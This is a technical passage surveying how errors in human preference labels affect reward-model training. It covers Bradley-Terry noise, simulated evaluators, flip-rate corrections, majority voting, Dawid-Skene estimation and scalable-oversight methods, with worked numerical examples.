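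Errors must also be independent across evaluators and occasions. The human fact-checkers' errors in the DeepMind study were far from independent, since a majority vote helped much less than it would have with independent errors.

Errors must also have no consistent direction. If an evaluator consistently overrated confident answers, the formula would count the excess as part of those answers' value.

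Finally, these models assume that mistakes become rare as the gap between the options grows. The PluriHarms ratings give some reason to doubt this, because people sometimes scored a clearly more harmful prompt well below a milder one, although they scored the prompts separately rather than comparing them. People can also get easy comparisons wrong because they aren't paying attention, misread the instructions or click the wrong option, and models with a constant mistake rate describe these errors.

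### Why β cannot be separated from the size of the rewards

A developer fits a reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose people choose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1 if β = 1, and about 0.5 if β = 2. The formula contains only the product of β and the gap, so doubling β and halving every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A developer therefore can't distinguish a careful evaluator who sees a small difference from a careless one who sees a large difference, however many comparisons they collect.

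Developers usually set β = 1, which measures reward in units of the evaluators' noise. More careless evaluators then produce a reward model with the same ranking but smaller gaps between scores. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength τ, for moving away from the starting model. Liu and colleagues show that the best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to sum to one. Halving every score therefore has the same effect as doubling τ. Noisier evaluators keep the trained model closer to the starting model, and a developer can undo this by lowering τ, without knowing β.

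That remedy works only if β is the same everywhere. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each evaluator a separate β. If two evaluators share the same values, their choices can be used to measure their relative reliability. If one picks A over B 88 percent of the time (log-odds of 2) and the other does so 73 percent of the time (log-odds of 1), the first has twice the β. But the same figures would arise if both were equally reliable and the first preferred A to B twice as strongly. Checking whether the ratio stays at two across many pairs helps, but it can't distinguish someone who is twice as consistent from someone who cares twice as much about everything.

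A single β also fits a mixed group of evaluators poorly. If half of them guess at random and half are nearly perfect, the group's accuracy never exceeds 75 percent, however large the gap between the options, but accuracy under the formula approaches 100 percent as the gap grows.

Variation between questions can do more harm, because it can turn noise into bias. Suppose evaluators have β = 2 when two answers differ only in tone and β = 0.5 when they differ only in accuracy. A developer who assumes β = 1 for both will learn a value of 2 for each unit of tone and 0.5 for each unit of accuracy. An answer that is one unit better in tone and two units less accurate than another is worse by 1 overall, but the reward model scores it higher by 1. This happens even though the evaluators favored the better answer more often than not in both kinds of comparison, and collecting more of the same labels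 would only make the estimates of the wrong values more precise. According to Liu and colleagues, some recent methods let β vary with the type of question or the evaluator's background for this reason.

### Simulated evaluators

To test how well a learning algorithm works with imperfect feedback, researchers often replace people with a program that distorts the true reward in a chosen way. They can then generate thousands of judgments easily and measure the result against the true reward.

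*Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) is an early example that used ratings instead of comparisons. A translation system produced one English version of each German or Chinese sentence and received one score, without seeing a correct translation. The undistorted score was BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. To make it more like a person's rating, the researchers rounded it to a coarse scale, added random variation, or raised it to a power to simulate a harsh or generous rater.

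The random variation was based on real ratings of 7,200 sentences, each rated by several online workers. People agreed most about very good and very bad translations and least about middling ones. A translation with an average rating of 50 out of 100 could easily receive anything from 20 to 80. As in the comparison models, the hard cases lie between the extremes, but here the error depends on the quality of one output rather than the gap between two.

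Random variation did the most damage. The system improved as much as it did with perfect ratings when the variance was about a fifth of that found in people, but improved about 30 percent less at the full human level. Rounding ratings to six or more levels did no harm, and the system still improved somewhat with only two. Harshness and generosity usually reduced the gain by less than a tenth. Only extreme harshness, which turned a score of 0.3 into about 0.008, reduced it by as much as 35 percent.

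The mild effect of harshness does not show that bias is harmless, because raising every score to the same power never changes which of two translations scores higher. Nguyen and colleagues did not simulate a rater who favors some feature of the text, such as long sentences, which is the sort of bias a system can learn. Real ratings were also less useful than the simulation suggested. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer and colleagues found that five-star ratings from eBay users were too unreliable to produce significant improvements. They had more success with feedback inferred from how people used the site's search.

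Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built simulated evaluators directly on the Bradley-Terry formula. Their benchmark covers robots that learn to walk, press a button or sweep an object into place. A simulated teacher compares two short clips of a robot's behavior in the following steps:

- If neither clip earns enough reward, the teacher skips the question.
- If the two clips earn nearly the same reward, the teacher declares a tie.
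- Otherwise the teacher picks a clip with the logistic probability, and can give less weight to earlier moments. With the benchmark's setting of 0.9 per step, something that happened ten steps before the end counts for about 35 percent of its value.
- With probability ε, the teacher then reports the opposite choice.

Lee and colleagues gave the teachers one imperfection at a time and tested two learning algorithms, with ten runs for each. Both algorithms learned fairly well from teachers whose labels were correct, including those who skipped questions or declared ties. Both often did badly with teachers who gave wrong labels, whether the errors came from the logistic formula with β = 1 or from reversing 10 percent of choices at random. Label smoothing, a standard technique that makes a learner less confident in each label, did not help. They drew no separate conclusion about the teacher with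 a short memory in their main discussion.

On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, ties and skipped questions were more useful than perfect answers to every question. Ties probably helped because they train the learner to give nearly equal clips similar scores, whereas a forced choice pushes the scores apart even when it is correct. If this carries over to people, it may be better to let evaluators declare two answers equal than to make them pick a winner.

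The reliability of the benchmark's noisy teacher also depends on the scale of a task's rewards. Because β multiplies the total reward of a clip, a teacher with β = 1 makes fewer errors in a task with large rewards than in one with small rewards. Results for this teacher in different tasks therefore don't reflect the same level of human reliability.

*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) called B-Pref a promising step but objected that its teachers were based on neither human data nor research on cognitive biases. It argued that feedback depends on the person and the setting, and changes as people learn or tire. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) noted that most earlier work on detecting noise had applied it uniformly, regardless of what the teacher was looking at. It proposed simulated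 noise that depends on features of the clips, on how similar the clips are, or on the gap between them.

### What happens when the model is wrong

Several studies have tested how harmful it is to assume that people are Boltzmann-rational when they are not. Most of these studies concern demonstrations, in which a program infers what a person wants from their actions. As with comparisons, the assumption is that people choose an action with probability proportional to exp(β × value). The results also apply to comparisons, but less directly.

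Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. A program then used their behavior in small artificial worlds to estimate how likely each possible set of rewards was. When the program wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise, its estimates were often worse than its initial ones, which used none of the behavior.

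In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond the few steps she considers. The program assumes she has weighed both, so it infers that the distant reward cannot be much larger. Watching her for longer would make it more confident in that conclusion.

Chan and colleagues also found that biased behavior, if correctly modelled, can reveal more about preferences than perfectly rational behavior. They simulated drivers with four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever they wanted, so their behavior gave almost no information about their preferences. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed swerved off the road to overtake. Observing a three-step planner therefore gave about one bit of information, enough to narrow four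 equally likely possibilities to two. In randomly generated worlds, every bias they tested except one based on loss aversion was more informative than perfect rationality at some setting.

Noise can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly consistent evaluator's choices reveal only which answer is better. When an evaluator is noisy, how often she chooses the better answer also reveals how much better it is. Under the logistic formula, the information that one choice gives about the size of a gap is β²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct choice. At a gap of 1, an evaluator with β = 2 provides about ninety times as much information as one with β = 10. This benefit depends on knowing β and, more generally, what kind of error people make.

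Knowledge of a person's bias can help even when it is inexact. Chan and colleagues found that a program that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. But they simulated all the people in these experiments and chose the biases themselves. With real evaluators, most of the difficulty is in finding the right type of bias.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tested the assumption of independent errors on real behavior. They give the example of someone who walks to work by a slower route four days in a row. A Boltzmann model that knows the person's goal treats each day as a fresh mistake and still predicts the faster route on the fifth. Their alternative applies the same exponential formula to whole policies, meaning complete rules for how to act in every situation:

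P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

A person draws one policy and keeps to it, so each observed action changes the prediction of later ones. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but a person can now make the same mistake consistently.

The researchers compared the two models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted people's moves no better than random guessing. The new model predicted them almost as well as a program trained on a large set of recordings of human play, although it adapted to each player from less than three minutes of the current game. The researchers also trained programs to cooperate with players simulated by each model, and those trained with the new model did better when paired with a program that imitated human play. The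 researchers knew the reward in Overcooked, so the study doesn't show how much the new model would improve estimates of what people want. The result is a further reason not to treat a human evaluator's repeated judgments as independent.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong model of human behavior can lead to either slightly wrong inferred rewards or absurd ones. This matters because no such model will ever be perfect.

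Their worst-case result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, they can construct a person whose behavior differs arbitrarily little from the model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest value possible. This holds even if every observed action is the one the person was most likely to take.

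The construction changes the person's behavior only in tiny intervals around the actions that appear in the data. In Hong and colleagues' illustration, actions run from 0 to 1 and the person's true reward favors actions near 0. She greatly overrates actions in an interval next to 1, but the interval is so narrow that her overall behavior barely changes. If the data consist of one action from that interval, the program infers that her reward favors actions near 1. Hong and colleagues consider such a person contrived, because her errors have to coincide exactly with the data.

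Under milder conditions they obtained a bound:

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π\*‖π̃)]

θ\* is the true reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones, while π\* is the person's actual behavior and π̃ the assumed model of it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model predicts the person's actions and is zero if the two agree. The average on the left is over possible datasets, and the one on the right is over the situations the person actually meets. The bound is proportional to the divergence. If c = 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, so the inferred parameters are typically off by 0.2 or less.

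The bound requires that a single set of reward parameters fit the data best. It also requires the probability of each action, in both the true and the assumed behavior, to be strongly log-concave in those parameters, with c measuring how strongly. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, an action's probability must not rise again once it has started to fall. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found an exception in a nine-square grid, where moving up was best at low and high values of the parameter but not in between.

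For a single Bradley-Terry comparison, the quantity corresponding to c is P(1 − P), which shrinks quickly as the gap grows. It is about 0.2 at a gap of 1 and below 0.01 at a gap of 5, so the factor 2/c rises from about 10 to about 300. Suppose that evaluators with β = 1 make the correct choice 2.3 percentage points less often than the formula predicts. The developer will then infer a gap of 0.89 when the true gap is 1, but only about 3.5 when the true gap is 5. So a small rate of careless mistakes on easy comparisons can greatly compress the scores of very good and very bad answers.

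Hong and colleagues checked their bound with simulated biases and with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they reached the pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then moved the assumed model in stages from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily as the model got closer to the imitation.

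This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which way to move the model because they knew where the pad was. A developer who collects human feedback on AI outputs cannot measure the divergence in the bound without knowing what the evaluators really value. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inferences that no one notices.

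### Changing β to offset cognitive bias

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose to keep the Bradley-Terry formula but give each judgment its own β. One of their examples is the Linda problem, a well-known puzzle about an outspoken philosophy graduate. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An LLM judge looks at the question and the person's choice and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

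β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is now a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for instance, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. A label with a β near zero has almost no influence on the reward model. Because D depends on the choice as well as the question, someone who answers the Linda problem correctly keeps full weight.

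The main test used a dataset of about 30,000 cases covering 30 cognitive biases, but the researchers left out the stereotyping cases. They turned each remaining case into a choice between a correct and a biased answer, and labeled the biased answer as preferred in a set share of them. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small language model that gave the correct answer 42.4 percent of the time before this training.

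| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers after training, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers after training, β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for each correct one, the model was also right only about 1.7 percent of the time with other fixed values of β and with values assigned at random. Because of the scale problem, a fixed β multiplies every gap by the same number and cannot change which answer the majority of labels leads the model to favor. The adjusted β can make the model favor the correct answer if it reduces the weight of biased labels to less than about a third of the weight of correct ones.

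The trained model's score on TruthfulQA, a separate test of truthfulness, did not change significantly. On a smaller dataset, the adjusted method also beat fixed values of β, with 49.2 percent correct compared with 9 to 10 percent. Its advantage there over the untrained model was not statistically significant because the test had only 21 questions.

The researchers built the biased labels from questions with known answers instead of collecting them from people, and they knew in advance which bias each question was meant to provoke. Real feedback mixes cognitive biases with differences in taste, and a judge that mistakes an unusual preference for a bias would wrongly overrule the person who holds it. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism.

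The method also depends heavily on the judge. For the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85 percent of the time, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types it recognised less than 55 percent of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 examples with known answers for each type to correct the judge where it tended to pick the wrong side. When three-quarters of the labels favour the wrong answer, information about the right one has to come from the judge and those examples. The method can correct human biases that a language model recognises, but it helps little with errors that the judge shares.

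## Models with a fixed error rate for each evaluator

The simplest model of careless mistakes assumes they are equally likely on every comparison, easy or hard. Its only parameter is the flip rate ε, the probability that a recorded label is the opposite of the correct one.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used a model of this kind in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early demonstration of learning from human comparisons. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers fitted a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula but assumed that people answered at random 10 percent of the time. A random choice between two clips is right half the time, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5 percent. They made the adjustment because people have a constant chance of error even when the difference in reward is extreme.

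### Order and spacing

Let P be the probability that an evaluator would prefer A to B if there were no flips. The recorded labels then favor A with probability

P̃ = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

If ε is below 0.5, flips pull every frequency towards one half but never past it. The better of two options therefore still wins most of their direct comparisons. But a developer who fits the Bradley-Terry formula (with β = 1) without allowing for flips underestimates the gap between the options. The table shows the effect when ε = 0.1.

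| True gap | Choices for the better option, no flips | With 10% flips | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88.6% | 2.05 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 2.20 |

Large gaps shrink much more than small ones, and no two options compared directly can appear more than 2.20 apart. This can reverse the order of options that nobody compared directly. Suppose A is 4 better than B, C is 3 better than B, and D lies halfway between C and B. People compare A with B, C with D, and D with B. A's inferred lead over B is 2.05. The gaps between C and D and between D and B each shrink from 1.5 to 1.12, which gives C an inferred lead over B of 2.24, so the reward model ranks C above A. A developer who puts the correct ε into the formula avoids this error.

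### The cost in data

Solving the equation for P gives P = (P̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε). Dividing by 1 − 2ε removes the distortion but magnifies the sampling error. With n comparisons, the variance of the corrected estimate is

P̃(1 − P̃) / [n(1 − 2ε)²]

Without flips, the variance would be P(1 − P)/n. When the two options are close, P and P̃ are both near one half, so the numerators are almost equal and flips multiply the number of comparisons needed by about 1/(1 − 2ε)². That factor is 1.2 at a flip rate of 5 percent, 4 at 25 percent, 25 at 40 percent and 100 at 45 percent. The factor is larger when one option is strongly preferred. If P = 0.9 and ε = 0.25, the numerator rises from 0.09 to 0.21, and the factor is about 9 instead of 4.

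The independence formula given earlier implies error rates of about 16 percent for the InstructGPT labels and 24 percent for Anthropic's. If all those errors were random flips, they would raise the number of labels needed by factors of about 2 and 4, which would be expensive but which a developer could afford.

Christiano and colleagues could compare real human labels with error-free ones because their tasks had known reward functions. In the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as error-free labels to equally efficient. In most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of error-free labels or slightly worse, and often matched the results from 40 percent fewer error-free labels. A flip rate of about 11 percent would explain the 40 percent figure, but the researchers also suspected disagreement between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling.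 On one robot task, human labels worked better than error-free ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright, which helped it learn.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, extended the result to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Let L(A) be the training loss if the label favors A, and L(B) the loss if it favors B. When the label favors A, their method replaces L(A) with

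[(1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

If A is the better answer, the label favors A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. When the loss is averaged over those two cases, the L(B) terms cancel and exactly L(A) remains. Label smoothing adds the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other, so it leaves a bias. For a simplified class of language models, and a starting model that produces varied enough answers, about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data is provably enough to match training on clean labels.

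In their main test, the researchers reversed 40 percent of the labels at random in 10,000 pairs, then trained GPT-2 Large on them to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier gave the corrected method's reviews an average score of 0.99, the same as with clean labels, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for label smoothing. By the formula, 10,000 pairs with that many flips are worth about 400 clean ones, which was evidently enough for such a simple task. The researchers reversed labels at one uniform rate, which is the kind of error the method corrects. The true error rate in Anthropic's human labels is unknown, so they assumed 10 percent. On those labels, the corrected method improved a small Llama 2 model's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 51 percent, compared with 46 percent for ordinary DPO.

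### Majority votes

Developers can also reduce flips by asking several people about the same item. If each of five evaluators is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

For p = 0.75, the three terms are 0.237, 0.396 and 0.264, so the majority of five evaluators is right about 90 percent of the time. With eleven evaluators, the majority is right 97 percent of the time. Voting helps weaker evaluators less. If five people are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 68 percent of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when p is below one half, so if five people are each right 45 percent of the time, their majority is right 41 percent of the time.

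If new pairs are cheap and the developer knows ε, a reward model learns more from single labels on many pairs than from several votes on each of fewer pairs. Five votes per pair cut the flip rate from 25 to about 10 percent, so training needs 1.6 times as many pairs as it would with clean labels, rather than 4 times as many. But each pair now takes five labels, so about eight labels are worth one clean label, compared with four if each person labels a new pair. Voting is more useful for a test set, or for deciding whether one output is safe, where the individual verdict has to be right.

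### Accepting bad outputs and rejecting good ones

A single flip rate gives both directions of error the same probability. This is often reasonable for comparisons, because a developer can show the two answers in random order, so that a habit of picking the first answer causes errors equally often in both directions. When evaluators accept or reject single outputs, they can reject good outputs and accept bad ones at very different rates. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that an evaluator accepts, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that she rejects.

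Suppose an evaluator accepts 85 percent of good outputs and 40 percent of bad ones, so her sensitivity is 85 percent and her specificity 60 percent. Her overall error rate depends on the share of good outputs she is given. If 90 percent are good, she is wrong 17.5 percent of the time, and if half are good, 27.5 percent. Her acceptance rates also understate differences between systems. She accepts 80.5 percent of outputs from a system with 90 percent good outputs and 76 percent from one with 80 percent, so a ten-point difference shrinks to 4.5 points. Someone who knew her sensitivity and specificity could calculate the true percentages of good outputs from her acceptance rates.

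Two different weaknesses could produce these errors. She may find it hard to tell good outputs from bad ones, or she may be too willing to accept. Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from radar engineering, separates the two. It assumes that she forms an impression of each output's quality, blurred by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and accepts the output if the impression exceeds a threshold. The distance between her average impressions of good and bad outputs is d′, which measures ability. The threshold's distance from the midpoint between those averages is c, and a negative c means that she leans towards acceptance. If H is the share of good outputs accepted and F the share of bad ones accepted, then

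d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Here z(0.85) = 1.04 and z(0.40) = −0.25, so d′ = 1.29 and c = −0.39.

With the same ability and a neutral threshold, the evaluator would accept 74 percent of good outputs and 26 percent of bad ones. If a developer told her to be strict enough to reject 95 percent of bad outputs, she would accept only 36 percent of good ones. Stricter instructions change her threshold, c, but not her ability to tell good outputs from bad, d′. To catch more bad outputs without losing good ones, she needs more skill, time or evidence.

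People who had AI help with detailed robot plans recognised more of the safe plans but fewer of the unsafe ones. The help may have lowered their threshold for accepting plans, and that alone could also explain the result, without any change in how well they could tell safe plans from unsafe ones.

### Estimating error rates without reference labels

Measuring sensitivity and specificity directly requires reference labels. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate both without them. Their problem came from medicine, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient and nobody knows the true answer. Their model gives each annotator an error table. For each true category, the table lists the probability that the annotator will choose each label. With two categories, the table reduces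 to the annotator's sensitivity and specificity.

It may seem impossible to learn who is right from labels alone, but three annotators with independent errors leave enough evidence in their agreement rates. Take yes-or-no questions and annotators who are equally accurate on both answers. Rescale each accuracy p to u = 2p − 1, so that guessing is 0 and perfection is 1. Two annotators then agree with probability (1 + u₁u₂)/2. Suppose the first and second agree on 74 percent of questions, the first and third on 66 percent, and the second and third on 62 percent. The products of their u values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

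u₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So u₁ = 0.8, which means the first annotator is right 90 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 percent for the second and 70 percent for the third. Two annotators would have only one agreement rate, which is not enough on its own to determine two unknown accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which applied the model to just two language models, started the estimation from 400 human labels and assumed that the language models were usually right.

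With more categories and many annotators, the estimation proceeds in alternating steps, a procedure known as expectation-maximisation (EM):

1. Guess the true label of every item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each annotator gives each label to items of each category. This produces the error tables and the share of items in each category.
3. Use those tables to recalculate the probability of each true label for every item.
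4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each item in proportion to its probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 multiplies the share of items in a category by the probability that each annotator would give the label they gave. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example in which this overturns a majority. One item in five belongs to category 1 and the rest to category 2. Two mediocre annotators choose category 1, and a better one chooses category 2. The first two would choose category 1 with probabilities 0.75 and 0.65 if it were correct, and 0.40 and 0.30 if it were not. The third would choose category 2 with probability 0.10 if category 1 were correct, and 0.80 if category 2 were. The two products are

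category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Category 1 therefore has a probability of only 11 percent, despite winning the vote two to one.

The model can also handle poor annotators. Someone who picks category 1 nine times in ten whatever the item has no effect on the result, because their label is equally likely whichever category is correct. Someone with a strong bias may rarely agree with the others and still provide a lot of information, and when there are only two categories, a person who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to crowd workers' labels for the meanings of 45 English words in context, with up to 25 labels per sentence. For most sentences, the model gave one meaning a high probability, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the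 labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. The accuracy of those probabilities depends on how well the model's assumptions hold.

One assumption is about whether the evaluators are mostly right or mostly wrong, because the data fit both possibilities equally well. In the three-annotator example, u₁ could also be −0.8, with accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 percent and every true label reversed. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which fits the model to LLM judges, picks the version that agrees better with majority votes. If most evaluators are usually wrong about something, this choice makes them look reliable and the few who are right look unreliable.

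The other assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the true label is known, one annotator's mistake doesn't change the probability that another makes the same mistake. Suppose the first annotator is right 90 percent of the time, the second is right 70 percent of the time, and the third copies the second. The second and third always agree with each other, and each agrees with the first on 66 percent of questions. The calculation above would then rate the second and third as perfect and the first, who is the most accurate, as right only 66 percent of the time. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that well-known extensions of the model keep this assumption, although language models that share training data violate it.

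Trusted labels can protect against both problems. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test of models that process sound and video, kept the answers fixed for a subset of items that five people had each labelled independently, and estimated the rest. But the trusted labels have to be accurate. The epidemiologists Walter and Irwig warned against assuming that one observer, such as a senior clinician, makes no errors, because this biases the estimated error rates of everyone else.

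All of these methods also assume that each item has one correct label. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe a study of television violence in which researchers used detailed definitions to achieve high agreement. The results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. On a contested question, Dawid and Skene's model would assign a high error rate to evaluators who hold a considered minority view.

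### When the error rate depends on the item

In Dawid and Skene's model, an annotator is as likely to misjudge an obvious case as a subtle one of the same category. An alternative called GLAD gives each item its own difficulty, but *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that GLAD gives each annotator only one ability score and assumes that errors are symmetric. In GLAD's usual form, a hard item can reduce annotators to guessing but cannot make them wrong more often than right. Some AI outputs do mislead most annotators, such as a fluent answer with a mistake that few people notice.

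Such items limit how much majority voting improves accuracy. Suppose evaluators are right 85 percent of the time on four-fifths of the items and 35 percent of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 75 percent, as in the earlier example, but a majority of five is right only about 83 percent of the time instead of 90. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 80 percent, because a large panel gets nearly every ordinary item right and nearly every misleading one wrong. The fact-checkers in the DeepMind study showed a similar shortfall.

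Correcting for the average flip rate can make an estimate less accurate. Suppose answer A is always better than answer B in some class of pairs, but people choose A only 40 percent of the time because B is more fluent. A developer who corrects for an average flip rate of 25 percent gets (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.30, which is further from the true value of 1 than the uncorrected 0.40.

Two recent methods try to handle errors that vary between items. The first is SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues proposed in the paper with the Cleanlab estimates. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two distributions so that the total difference between matched entries is as small as possible. One distribution consists of answers with their recorded scores, and the other consists of the same answers with the reward model's predicted scores. The difference between two entries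 is small if the answers are similar in meaning and the scores are close. An answer with a wrongly low score therefore matches poorly if the reward model gives similar answers high scores. The method matches only a set share of the data, ideally about the share with correct labels, and the reward model does not train on the rest.

SelectiveRM needs no trusted labels, but it relies on correct labels being more consistent with their neighbours than wrong ones. If evaluators routinely overrate confident answers, the biased labels are consistent with one another and the method keeps them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail when errors resemble a systematic pattern.

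The same group's later method uses a small set of trusted labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate two error rates for every item x: μ(x), the chance that a good answer gets a bad label, and ν(x), the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. These are the complements of sensitivity and specificity, except that they now vary from item to item. Noisy labels alone generally cannot reveal them. The method therefore trains a small network to predict both rates, uses them to convert each recorded label r (1 for good, 0 for bad) into an estimate of the true one,

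(r − ν(x)) / (1 − μ(x) − ν(x))

and adjusts the network until the converted labels, together with the content of the answers, resemble the trusted set as closely as possible. It then trains the reward model with a corrected loss like that of Chowdhury and colleagues, but with separate rates for each item.

The researchers tested both methods on three public datasets. They treated the original labels as correct, kept 5 percent as the trusted set, and flipped some of the others at rates that varied between items. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the correct test labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than predicting the average every time.

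| Method | Trusted labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM, one error rate for all items | Yes | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Using one error rate for every item lost most of the benefit. That version also used the same error rate in both directions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of differences between items. CleanRM had the highest R² of more than twenty methods on all three datasets, although several others had a lower average absolute error. The gains carried over when the researchers used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Its safety score on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, was 0.794 with CleanRM and 0.665 with no correction.

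These results are good evidence that a few reliable labels can make a large unreliable dataset useful when the errors are known to be flips. They are weaker evidence about human error, because the researchers generated each item's flip rate from another reward model's predictions, and the "correct" labels for UltraFeedback came from a language model. The proof that the corrected loss is unbiased requires the estimated rates to be right and μ(x) + ν(x) to be below 1 for every item. When the sum equals 1, the label carries no information, and when it is above 1, the label is evidence for the opposite answer. The proof therefore excludes the items on which evaluators are most misleading. The method also needs trusted labels, which are hardest to get for outputs that no one can check reliably.

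### Specialists who can only rule answers out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) covers tasks for which no single person can supply the right answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. The method uses such judgments to measure an AI system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with K options, where each option belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer is the option in that specialist's field. A yes gives an ordinary label, and a no rules out one option.

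Let A be the system's accuracy and q the share of ruled-out options that its answers avoid. A correct answer always avoids the ruled-out option. A wrong answer coincides with it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the random choice of specialist makes every wrong option equally likely to be the one ruled out. Hence 1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 90 percent of the time is right 70 percent of the time (3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7). This estimate is unbiased even if the questions vary in difficulty, because the developer controls the randomness and doesn't have to guess how people err.

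Ruling out an option gives less information than naming the right one, so the method needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels for the same precision. That is about 4 times as many in this example, but 71 times as many for a system that is right 20 percent of the time with sixteen options. In an experiment on summaries of medical papers, a language model's estimated accuracy was 68.8 percent from ruled-out options and 70.4 percent from ordinary labels. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with sixteen industries, the estimate was 10.8 percent from ruled-out options, with a standard deviation of about 16 points, and 19.4 percent from ordinary labels. Combining the two kinds of label, weighted by their precision, usually gave steadier estimates than either kind alone.

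Yin and colleagues also used the signal to guide software that designs AI workflows automatically. The resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. For each search method, they tried both q and the corrected accuracy as the score to maximise, and reported whichever did better.

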